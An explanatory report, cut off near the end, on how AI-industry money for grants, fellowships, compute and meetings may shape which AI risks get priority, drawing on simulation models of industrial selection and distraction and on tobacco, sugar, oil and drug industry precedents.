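# Industry funding of meetings, grants, fellowships and compute, and its effect on which AI risks get priority

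## What industry pays for in AI safety and what that money could change

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make models behave as people intend (alignment), build safeguards against misuse and advise governments on rules. They work in universities, nonprofits, public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the companies that build AI systems. Those companies also fund outside research and discussion, as do people who became rich from AI shares.

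People disagree about which AI harms should come first. Some give priority to catastrophic risks, which are possible large-scale disasters from advanced AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that its operators can no longer control. They argue that such an event might be irreversible, so work to prevent it has to start before there is proof that it will happen. Others give priority to harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring, fraud and dependence on chatbots. They argue that these harms have victims now, and that talk of future disaster may draw money and attention away from them. Many researchers reject the choice, but a funder with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to put something first. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that addiction and the loss of skills get too little attention, treats the choice as a kind of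 triage and attributes the current priorities partly to company-led initiatives. Whether company money affects these priorities is disputed, and critics disagree about which side it favours.

### Four channels

Industry money reaches outsiders mainly through academic grants, fellowships, compute credits and convenings.

Academic grants are the most familiar form of industry funding. In February 2026 Britain announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads, to 60 projects in eight countries. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund has about £27 million, of which £5.6 million, roughly a fifth, comes from OpenAI. Universities receive OpenAI's money pooled with that of other funders.

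A fellowship pays a person instead of a project. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, running from September 2026 to February 2027, with mentors from the company but no access to its internal systems. Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* gives the terms as $3,850 a week plus about $15,000 a month in computing, or about $80,000 in pay and $70,000 in computing over the whole programme. OpenAI's published list of priority areas includes ethics and privacy as well as severe misuse, so it spans both sides of the dispute. Policy fellowships instead place a specialist in a government office, a legislature or a think tank, with an outside body paying the salary.

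Compute credits are free or discounted use of a company's computers or models, and they matter because modern AI research is expensive to run. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million, at $50 million a year for five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That is several times the size of the Alignment Project. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists Imperial College London among the beneficiaries and reports that the college had given no details of which projects would benefit. OpenAI offers researchers much smaller amounts, up to $1,000 in credits that expire after a year, and recipients must follow the company's usage policies.

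Convenings, meetings that bring chosen people together on a research or policy question, are harder to price because the cost often sits inside a larger grant. In April 2026 OpenAI published economic policy proposals in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which also promised discussions at a new "Workshop" in Washington and grants for work that built on the ideas. More than 400 people and organisations responded. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winning projects, which share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, or about $71,000 of each per project. Two of the 14 are effectively convenings: a bipartisan commission on AI and the American workforce, and a network of working groups on economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*,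 placed the winners across the political spectrum. OpenAI invited them to challenge its proposals as well as test or build on them, but its proposals were still the starting point.

### Whose money it is

"Industry funding" can mean three things, and arguments about it often go wrong because people mean different ones. The most direct is money or goods from an AI company, such as computing from Nvidia. The second is funding from bodies that companies finance together, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers whose AI Safety Fund began with $10 million. The third is AI-derived philanthropy, which is giving by founders, staff and investors whose wealth comes from AI companies. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), and one projection puts new giving from AI fortunes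 at around $37 billion a year.

Some donors fit more than one category. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which predates the current AI boom. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One Coefficient grant can be larger than a company's whole programme. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone in *Our funding*.

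A private donor's gift can count as industry money if the donor's fortune consists of AI shares, because the budget for examining AI companies then rises and falls with the value of those companies. TNW wrote that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." A finding that badly damaged a leading company could then shrink the next round of grants, even if no donor intended it. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump make a more partisan argument, accusing the safety community of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a related charge about the backers of groups that publish warnings. Some of those accusers compete with Anthropic, so the charge needs checking, but it shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

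Recipients tend to answer that no company chose them or can cut them off. The Horizon fellowship, which places specialists in US federal agencies and congressional offices, accepts foundation money but no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. The Tarbell Center, which pays journalists to cover AI, told the Washington Examiner for its article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that it keeps strict editorial independence from every donor. A philanthropic fund can also present itself as a remedy for company influence. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI developers have an incentive to prefer safety measures that improve their own finances, so someone else should pay for safety work.

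A fund can lose half its budget when AI shares fall, even if no company directs it. Some recipients have stricter funding rules than the usual defence requires. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free model access.

### Agenda-setting, biased results and lobbying

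Industry money might change which risks get studied. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and software that ranks job applicants. A university group sends it two proposals, one to test whether the chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus and the other to test whether the ranking software marks down older applicants. The company pays $400,000 for the virus study and nothing for the age study. The group does the virus study well and publishes an honest answer.

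That is agenda-setting, which means influence over which problems people study and discuss, rather than over the answers they reach. A referee could check every line of the virus paper and find no fault, because the effect of the money was that no one wrote a paper on older applicants.

Biased results are a separate problem. Suppose the group, hoping for a second grant, tests the chatbot on ten volunteers over a weekend, finds no effect and announces that the chatbot is safe. That conclusion is wrong, or at least unsupported, and a larger study could show this. Lobbying begins when the company's staff take the virus paper to legislators and ask for a law that suits the company. They are trying to influence the legislators' decision, and the paper itself may be sound. These definitions would still apply if the company paid for the age study and ignored the virus.

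*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) alleges bias in the statistical standards used across several studies involving Meta. Meta's internal research on the benefits of its platform for well-being accepted results with p-values up to 0.1. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. A later collaboration with academics looked for harm to the 2020 US election and found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who stayed off the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076 and the researchers called the result not significant. Such corrections are ordinary good practice, but the paper objects that benefits faced a looser test than harms.

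Safeguards against biased findings do little to stop funders from setting the research agenda. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and child safety, which concerns a present harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reported that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings. Those terms protect the conclusions but don't affect which subjects OpenAI chooses to fund.

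A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to find the truth also stands to gain from a particular answer. The term describes a person's situation and does not imply misconduct. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers with ties to the AI industry, accepts that they have conflicts of interest but argues that these are not significant because most work in AI ethics is critical of AI. This is a fair reply to the charge that philosophers have become less critical, but a weaker reply to the charge of agenda-setting, since a field can be critical throughout and still focus its criticism on the topics that funders prefer.

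Capture is an outcome in which a regulator or research field stops serving the public and starts serving the industry it should examine. Some definitions are stricter than others. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include most successful lobbying. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires that industry bend regulation towards private welfare at the public's expense. The stricter test is more useful but harder to apply here, because the two camps in AI safety disagree about what the public most needs protection from. People therefore disagree about whether a shift of attention towards catastrophic risks is capture or good sense.

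Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10. These counts show how widely the experts share each concern, not how much influence companies have.

### Three questions for the evidence

The claim that industry money has shifted AI safety's priorities requires evidence that the money reached AI safety work, that funded work differs from other work, and that the money caused the difference.

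Whether an AI safety organisation is industry-funded depends on what counts as funding. METR has taken no cash from AI companies but has used their models for free. Epoch AI's largest listed grants come from a Facebook fortune whose owner also invested in Anthropic. Researchers can reach opposite findings from the same records, depending on whether they code these organisations as "funded" or "independent".

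There may be too little independent AI research to compare with industry-funded work. Industry dominates the field's computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, according to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Computer science conferences also depend on the same companies, as Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) documented. If nearly all researchers have received computing credits or a grant, or attended a sponsored conference, the comparison group will be either very small or not very independent.

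Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because funders choose people who already agree with them. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, half study catastrophic risks and half study present harms. A company that prefers the work on catastrophic risks gives grants to 20 people who already do it. A year later, a survey finds that all 20 funded researchers study catastrophic risks, compared with 30 of the other 80, or 38%. The gap is large even though the money hasn't changed anybody's topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this way of choosing "industrial selection" and stress that the chosen researchers can be entirely sincere.

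Grants can change what a field works on even if they don't change any recipient's views. If each of the 20 recipients uses the grant to hire a student who takes up the supervisor's subject, the field grows to 120 people, 70 of them working on catastrophic risks, and that subject's share rises from 50% to 58%. A study that measures only changes in recipients' views will miss this effect.

OpenAI's policy grants illustrate the difficulty. Comparing the 14 winners with the hundreds who lost would mix the effect of the money with whatever made OpenAI pick those 14. Comparing the winners' work before and after the grant would help, though some may have changed direction in order to apply. Choosing randomly among qualified applicants would show more clearly how a grant affects the person who gets it. But the losers would have read the same call for proposals, and some would have shaped their plans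 to fit it, so the comparison would miss that influence.

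## Formal models of how funding shifts a field without changing anyone's views

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a grant has changed a researcher's judgement, but a programmer can rule this out in a computer simulation. Philosophers of science have simulated research communities whose members ignore who pays them, then added a funder with a commercial interest. With that funder present, the community often fails to find the truth.

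### Industrial selection

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use a simulation to try to explain how cardiologists came to trust heart-rhythm drugs that a later trial found to be deadly. The simulation has 20 researchers, who don't know that giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher tests whichever option they think is better, 50 to 100 times depending on their productivity. They then update their beliefs from their own and their neighbours' results using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

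Researchers also measure success in different ways, so one person's method might show the drug working 45% of the time and another's 52%. Now and then a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. Productive researchers are more likely to be copied.

In the model, the company looks for researchers whose methods favor the drug by more than a set margin (three percentage points in the main runs) and pays them to run 20 or 100 extra trials a round, asking for nothing in return. The extra trials give everyone more favorable data and lead more newcomers to learn the favorable methods. Even paying for 20 extra trials made the community clearly less likely to settle on the right answer. No researcher changed method, and the payments affected beliefs about the drug only by changing the evidence in circulation.

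The company can select among methods only if researchers use different ones, so the variety that philosophers usually count as a strength makes the company's influence possible. In the simulations, public funding deepened the bias when the agency funded anyone who ran enough trials. If the threshold were 75 trials a round, a researcher who ran 60 would miss out, but 20 company-funded trials would bring the total to 80. Public funding reduced the bias only if the agency ignored company-funded trials when judging applicants.

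Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company knows in advance whose methods will suit it. In their model, the company funds some of 100 scientists, sees what they find, and becomes more likely to fund those whose results it likes. The company still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied widely it could push the community to the wrong answer. The model has no hiring, so the bias doesn't depend on newcomers copying their elders. But it does give the company a lot of power by letting it fund as many scientists as it wants.

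A second funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the company to influence the field. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that public agencies might try lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check. A lottery has a practical advantage over ignoring company-funded work, because the agency doesn't need to know who has taken company money.

### A worked example with topics

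Newcomers in Holman and Bruner's simulation inherit methods, but the same process can apply to topics. Suppose half of a field's researchers study topic A, and a company doubles their output. Each year the field refills 20% of its posts in proportion to each topic's output, so topic A, which now produces two-thirds of the papers, gets two-thirds of the new posts.

Call the share of researchers on topic A *p*. Their output is 2*p*, everyone else's is 1 − *p*, and the total is 1 + *p*. Next year's share is therefore:

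0.8*p* + 0.2 × 2*p*/(1 + *p*)

The share starts at 50% and rises to 53% after one year, about 66% after five and 78% after ten, though nobody has changed topic. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Scenario | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company doubles output on topic A | 50% | 66% | 78% |
| Public agency also rewards high output, so output on A triples | 50% | 72% | 85% |
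| Output decides only half of appointments, and the rest follow the field's current mix | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Company switches to the other topic after year 5 | 50% | 66% | 49% |
| Second funder doubles output on the other topic from the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The timing of the second funder matters because balanced funding stops the drift more easily than it reverses it. If the second funder arrives in year ten and doubles the output of everyone on the other topic, the two effects cancel and topic A's share stays at 78%. If it instead matches the company's total spending, each person on the other topic gets more, because the same money is split among fewer people. Topic A's share then falls, but only to about 58% after another ten years.

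The example assumes that the company always wants the same thing, which is doubtful for AI. Attention to catastrophic risks might help a company by drawing notice away from harms its products cause now, or hurt it by leading to strict limits on new models. OpenAI funds work on both sides of the dispute. A company that changes its mind can undo its own effect, as the fourth row shows, and one that funds both topics equally has no effect on the balance between them.

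The other assumption is that output decides who gets hired. Universities also hire to fill teaching gaps, which would slow the drift. A field that refilled only 5% of its posts a year would take roughly four times as long to shift by the same amount. But a nonprofit that uses a company grant to create a job on topic A changes the mix immediately, whatever anyone has published. The percentages are better read as an illustration of how a moderate advantage builds up than as a forecast for AI safety.

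### Selective sharing

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who tries to influence policy makers rather than the scientists they rely on. An established treatment works 50% of the time, and a new one works slightly more often, say 55%. Scientists test whichever they think is better and share their results. Policy makers run no tests, initially doubt the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist represents an industry that prefers the old treatment, sees all the results and shows policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

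The propagandist passes on only genuine results. If a treatment works 55% of the time, a ten-patient study has about a 26% chance of recording success in fewer than half its patients. Twenty scientists running such studies therefore produce about five misleading results a round by chance. With 100 patients per study, the chance of a misleading result falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it is below one in 1,000.

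In many runs the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Policy makers did better if they listened to more scientists, if the new treatment was much better than the old one, or if the studies were large. They often did worse when the field had more scientists but each policy maker still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more results to choose from.

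On average, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policy maker's confidence in the truth by a number above 1 each round, and the propagandist's selection of evidence multiplies it by a number below 1. When the product of these two numbers is below 1, a longer scientific debate leaves policy makers further from the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist pay for studies and publish only the convenient ones. The best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. With money for 1,000 patients, a single large study would almost certainly show that the new treatment is better. In a thousand studies of one patient each, the treatment would fail in about 450, which the propagandist could publish. Passing on other people's results was cheaper, though, and often more effective than paying for new ones, especially when the field was large and the question hard. Journalists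 who reported one result from each side also slowed the policy makers down, even without bad intentions.

This model suggests how a small change in what researchers study could become a larger change in what officials hear. A company could fund researchers who already work on its preferred topic, then send their papers to legislators. Weatherall and colleagues expect these two strategies to reinforce each other. However, the model is about wrong answers to a single question, so it doesn't directly explain why one risk gets more attention than another.

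Schöppl's *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (2025) models something closer to agenda-setting. In some of the simulations, industry steers scientists towards experiments that are unlikely to teach them much. Schöppl concluded that industry influence is a plausible threat to collective reasoning even under very optimistic assumptions.

### Industrial distraction

Industrial distraction means funding or promoting sound research on other causes or problems, which draws attention away from the funder's product. Coca-Cola's support for exercise research is the standard example. Exercise does affect weight, so the research can be accurate and still mislead people about how much soda matters.

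*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) showed that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that soda is driving up obesity and a 40% chance that inactivity is. Obesity would rise with probability 0.9 if both causes were at work, 0.8 if only one was, and 0.1 if neither was. When the person learns that obesity has risen, Bayes' rule raises the probability for soda from 60% to 77%. When they then learn that inactivity is definitely a cause, the probability for soda falls to 63%. The new fact is true and isn't about soda, but it cancels most of the effect of the evidence against soda. Statisticians call this "explaining away".

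O'Connor and Freeborn respond to the objection that accurate information should make people's beliefs more accurate. They argue that the audience receives too much information about one cause and too little about the other, and that companies pick causes the public isn't already thinking about. This is reasonable, but it means the harm depends on the overall mix of information, so nobody can identify distraction by examining a single study.

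Explaining away also requires two possible causes of the same harm. Discrimination in hiring and an engineered pandemic are separate harms, so learning that a chatbot could help someone make a virus gives a rational person no reason to doubt that hiring software discriminates. If research on catastrophic risks distracts from present harms, it must do so by using up limited money and attention, which this model leaves out. The model better fits disputes over who or what is to blame for one harm, such as whether criminals or a chatbot's design are at fault for fraud committed with the chatbot.

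Another version of distraction concerns a policy's side effects. Suppose a law has an 80% chance of doing good and a 50% chance of doing harm, each worth 1 point, so its expected value is 0.3. If new research raises the chance of harm to 90%, the expected value falls to −0.1, even though the benefit is as likely as before. This version applies more easily to AI, because a company could fund careful research on the costs of a proposed AI law and none on its benefits.

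### How technology companies might do this

Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied both ideas to technology companies in 2025. Their examples of distraction come from social media companies, which they argue moved attention from platform design to users' behaviour. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with research on labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Such research can be useful, but it treats users' choices as the problem to fix.

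They also describe mechanisms other than funding. Companies can keep unwelcome internal findings private, publish welcome ones and choose study designs that are unlikely to detect harm. They can also decide which data outsiders see, which affects the choice of topic even for researchers who take no money. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four selected labs receive data about teenage users but may not ask what content those teenagers saw. Meta's research had found that content close to eating-disorder material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for others. The labs therefore can't study a kind of exposure that Meta had already linked to possible harm.

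Access to company data can affect a field the way grants do in Holman and Bruner's simulation. In Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, the academic leaders already had ties to the company, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. Journals favor papers that use big datasets, so researchers with privileged access publish well and may go on to become editors and reviewers.

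These examples were chosen to support an argument, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Some also have innocent explanations. Privacy law makes it harder to share what users saw, and a warning label is easier to test than a redesigned platform. The paper says little about AI beyond noting that AI companies promote benefits such as better crop yields and medical diagnosis.

### What data could confirm or refute

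If industrial selection is occurring, people who receive company money should have favoured the company's preferred topics or methods before their first grant. Afterwards they should publish more and train more students, and the field should change mainly because new researchers join it. If recipients mostly switched topics after being paid, the funding would be changing researchers' views instead. If new researchers were no more likely to resemble funded researchers than unfunded ones, the hiring part of the theory would be wrong.

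Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval rules limit industry's influence by narrowing the range of methods. If so, selection of methods should be weaker where regulators specify how to run a study, which offers another test. Such rules wouldn't stop a funder from choosing between topics.

Selective sharing predicts that the studies a company circulates will be smaller and more one-sided than the literature as a whole, and that the views of officials who consult few scientists will be furthest from expert opinion. If a company's briefings looked like a random sample of published work, that would be evidence against selective sharing. Distraction predicts that funded research will be sound but concentrated on causes other than the product, and that people who read this research will blame the product less. An experiment could test the second prediction.

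*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The researchers checked 295 papers on social media in seven leading journals for authors with recent funding from, work with or employment at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half of the papers had at least one such author, although only 21% of the 1,210 authors had these ties. The most heavily supported tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. We would expect this concentration if companies repeatedly backed a few chosen researchers.

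As expected, company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The misinformation group had nearly twice as many papers as the platform group, but its papers received about half as many citations each. Ties were about as common in the other three groups, on mental health, social networks and political behaviour, as in the field overall, so any tilt is limited to part of the field.

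Industrial selection could explain this pattern, but so could company money persuading researchers to change topic. Researchers might also have gained company ties because they were already well known.

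## Internal documents and funding comparisons from tobacco, drugs, food and fossil fuels

Publication records show who took company money but rarely why the company chose them. Internal letters, minutes and memos sometimes explain the choice. Whistleblowers and lawsuits have made public millions of pages of tobacco company documents, and researchers have found smaller sets from the sugar and oil industries.

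### Tobacco

In 1954 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Studies had begun to link smoking with lung cancer, and Hill persuaded the companies to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, an article on the advocacy site PRWatch, quotes an account in which Hill reasoned that sponsoring medical research was the best publicity available, partly because calling for new studies implied that the existing ones were inadequate.

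By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million on research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that much of this research was sound but report that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive or smoking as dangerous. They looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The grants also helped in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

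In an internal memo, the tobacco industry described its wider aim with the words "doubt is our product". David Michaels, a public health professor, described the memo at a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). The industry also sent doctors a newsletter with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

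The European Environment Agency traces similar efforts on second-hand smoke back to the 1970s. Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers, according to *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*. In Southeast Asia, tobacco companies paid researchers from five countries through a Washington law firm and urged them to seek assignments from government bodies to make the group more credible. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* found that these consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. The companies also sponsored symposia on second-hand smoke. Research that Abdalla and Abdalla cite found these symposia more skewed and of poorer quality than events without tobacco money, but the companies still cited them.

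Five companies also financed the Center for Indoor Air Research. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research at the University of Colorado, told the National Academies workshop that the centre's many peer-reviewed projects covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air, and that none focused on second-hand smoke. A smaller set, done without peer review, dealt with second-hand smoke, and lawyers used those projects in court.

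Indoor air was a useful subject for tobacco companies because many things can make it unhealthy. In its 1990s talking points, Philip Morris blamed children's breathing problems on damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. O'Connor and Freeborn's model of distraction requires a harm like this, with several possible causes.

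A 1998 legal settlement closed both the council and the indoor air centre, and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. The internal documents leave little doubt about what the companies wanted, but they are less useful for judging how much difference a given grant made, since a scientist who studied carpets with the centre's money might have done so anyway.

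### Sugar

In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, secretly paid Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, discounted the evidence against sugar. Cristin Kearns of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues described the arrangement in 2016 and argued that the reviewers had applied a double standard to studies linking sugar with heart disease. The foundation later paid for experiments on rats in Birmingham, England. Early results suggested that sugar might raise levels of blood fats and of an enzyme that earlier work had tied to bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project without publishing the results, according to *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*.

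Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, examined the same episode and found no conspiracy. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises their argument, which rests on the order of events. The Harvard group had just finished a study funded by the dairy industry, which was dismayed by the result that saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The sugar industry heard about the study afterwards and paid the researchers to develop their ideas in a review. At the time, food companies were financing both sides of the argument, journals didn't require authors to disclose such payments, and the American Heart Association already favoured eating less fat.

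Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the group's earlier findings had no bearing on whether its review was biased, and denied having concluded that the review changed the course of policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that Kearns's team had told journalists the review helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades", and that the team had no evidence the review would have been different without the money.

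Given the historians' evidence, the foundation probably did not change anyone's mind. The evidence fits industrial selection very well, because the foundation picked researchers who had already reached the conclusion it wanted. It got a long review in a leading journal, and nobody can now check whether they would have written it without the funding.

The foundation's purpose is clearer in its papers on tooth decay. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) draws on 319 documents kept by a scientific adviser to the foundation. In its 1950 annual report, the foundation acknowledged evidence against sugar and said it aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". From 1967 it helped fund British research on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up plaque.

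In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. The sugar foundation appointed a president who had run the institute's grants section, and moved its headquarters close to the National Institutes of Health. In October 1969 the foundation convened an expert panel on research priorities, which included eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out table sugar as the worst cause of decay, was not on the panel.

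The foundation then sent the institute a report. Kearns and colleagues compared it line by line with the institute's 1971 call for proposals and found that 78% of the report had gone into the call. Of the 274 lines in which the institute described its priorities, 110 (40%) copied or closely paraphrased the industry's text. The call did not mention a standard test to rank foods by the damage they do to teeth, though the institute's advisers had discussed one at a workshop in March 1970 and nobody there had argued against it.

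Most of the favoured ideas failed. Enzyme mouthwashes that had worked in animals didn't work in people, and adding phosphates to food had no effect. Fluoride treatments and sealants did better. The burden of dental disease in children fell by more than 30% over the 1970s, though 64% of children still had decay. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children. Industry lobbying and the lack of a standard test were major reasons the proposal failed.

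This is close to a complete record of a meeting that fed into a public research agenda, but the institute may have copied the industry's text because it already agreed with it. In September 1969, a month before the industry's panel met, one of the institute's scientific directors told a foundation symposium that eliminating sugar was "not practical as a public health measure". Kearns and colleagues concede that they don't know why the institute took that view.

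### Oil and coal

*Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) cites three planning documents about universities. A 1978 manual for industries facing regulation recommended hiring leading experts or giving them grants, but discreetly, because "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". In a leaked 1998 memo, the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade body, planned to cooperate with "all major scientists whose research in this field supports our position" and to organise campus debates on climate science. In 2017 a public relations firm proposed Princeton University to BP as a partner that could help with "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon".

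The manual advised changing experts' views without their noticing. The Petroleum Institute instead planned a form of industrial selection. BP's advisers planned for the company to gain from Princeton's good name, whatever the university's scientists published. These three plans don't prove that any company carried them out. However, BP was still sponsoring a climate research programme at Princeton in 2024, two years after the university cut ties with some fossil fuel companies.

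There is better evidence in law that companies paid for research and then used it. In 1997, while Exxon was appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards were inappropriate. Courts at every level later cited articles that Exxon had funded, and Exxon's lawyers cited them without mentioning the funding. In Canada, emails released under freedom of information law showed that the coal company TransAlta helped to assign, review and publicise research by a University of Alberta professor. The research found no harm to people living near coal plants, and TransAlta used it to lobby against phasing the plants out.

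Hiltner and colleagues found only 35 publications on fossil fuel ties to universities in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of these, 21 were reports by campaign groups, students and academic staff, published outside the academic literature. Three of the 14 academic publications tested the effects of those ties. Research is scarce even though six fossil fuel companies and their allied foundations gave US universities at least $770 million between 2010 and 2020. Secrecy is one reason. When a researcher surveyed 31 organisations that had taken ExxonMobil's money for malaria work, only one replied.

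### Funded and independent results

Internal documents are available for cases that someone sued over or investigated. Comparisons of industry-funded and independent studies cover many more cases, but they provide no evidence of motive.

Barnes and Bero asked in 1998 why published reviews of second-hand smoke reached different conclusions. They recorded each review's topic, year, sponsor and peer-review status, and found that only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion. Bero told the National Academies workshop that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely to find second-hand smoke harmless. The figure must be a ratio of odds unless hardly any independent reviews found no harm, because 90 times any probability above about 1% exceeds 100%. If one independent review in ten found no harm (odds of 1 to 9), the odds for tobacco-funded reviews would be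 90 times as high, or 10 to 1, and about 91% of them would have found no harm.

Drug research is a harder test, because regulators often prescribe how companies run their trials. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues pooled 25 papers covering almost 3,000 studies in one analysis and found that industry-sponsored studies reported statistically significant benefits more often than other studies. They found no significant difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in the usual signs of bias, such as poor randomisation.

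A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor if the sponsor picks the comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can correctly show whether a drug is better than nothing, but doctors want to know whether it is better than a rival's product. The choice of comparison thus sets the agenda within a single study and tilts its results. Companies can also leave out disappointing trials, and internal files from one drug company revealed a plan to publish only significant findings. A more innocent possible explanation for favourable results is that companies pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising.

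Nutrition research shows a similar bias toward funders. Industry-sponsored studies of dairy food and heart disease found a larger benefit, on average, than independent studies, which found almost none. Gary Sacks, a public health scientist at Deakin University, and colleagues checked 1,461 articles from 2018 in the ten most-cited nutrition journals. Scientific American reported their findings under the headline *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*. Sacks also complained that food companies were skewing which questions researchers asked.

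### Which questions industry pays for

Alice Fabbri, a pharmacy researcher at the University of Sydney, and colleagues measured that influence more directly in a 2018 scoping review, a type of review that maps the research on a question without combining it into one estimate. They searched three databases for studies in any field up to September 2017, followed up references and asked experts for more. They excluded opinion pieces and studies that dealt only with methods, results or conclusions, which left 36 articles about the first stage of research, deciding what to study.

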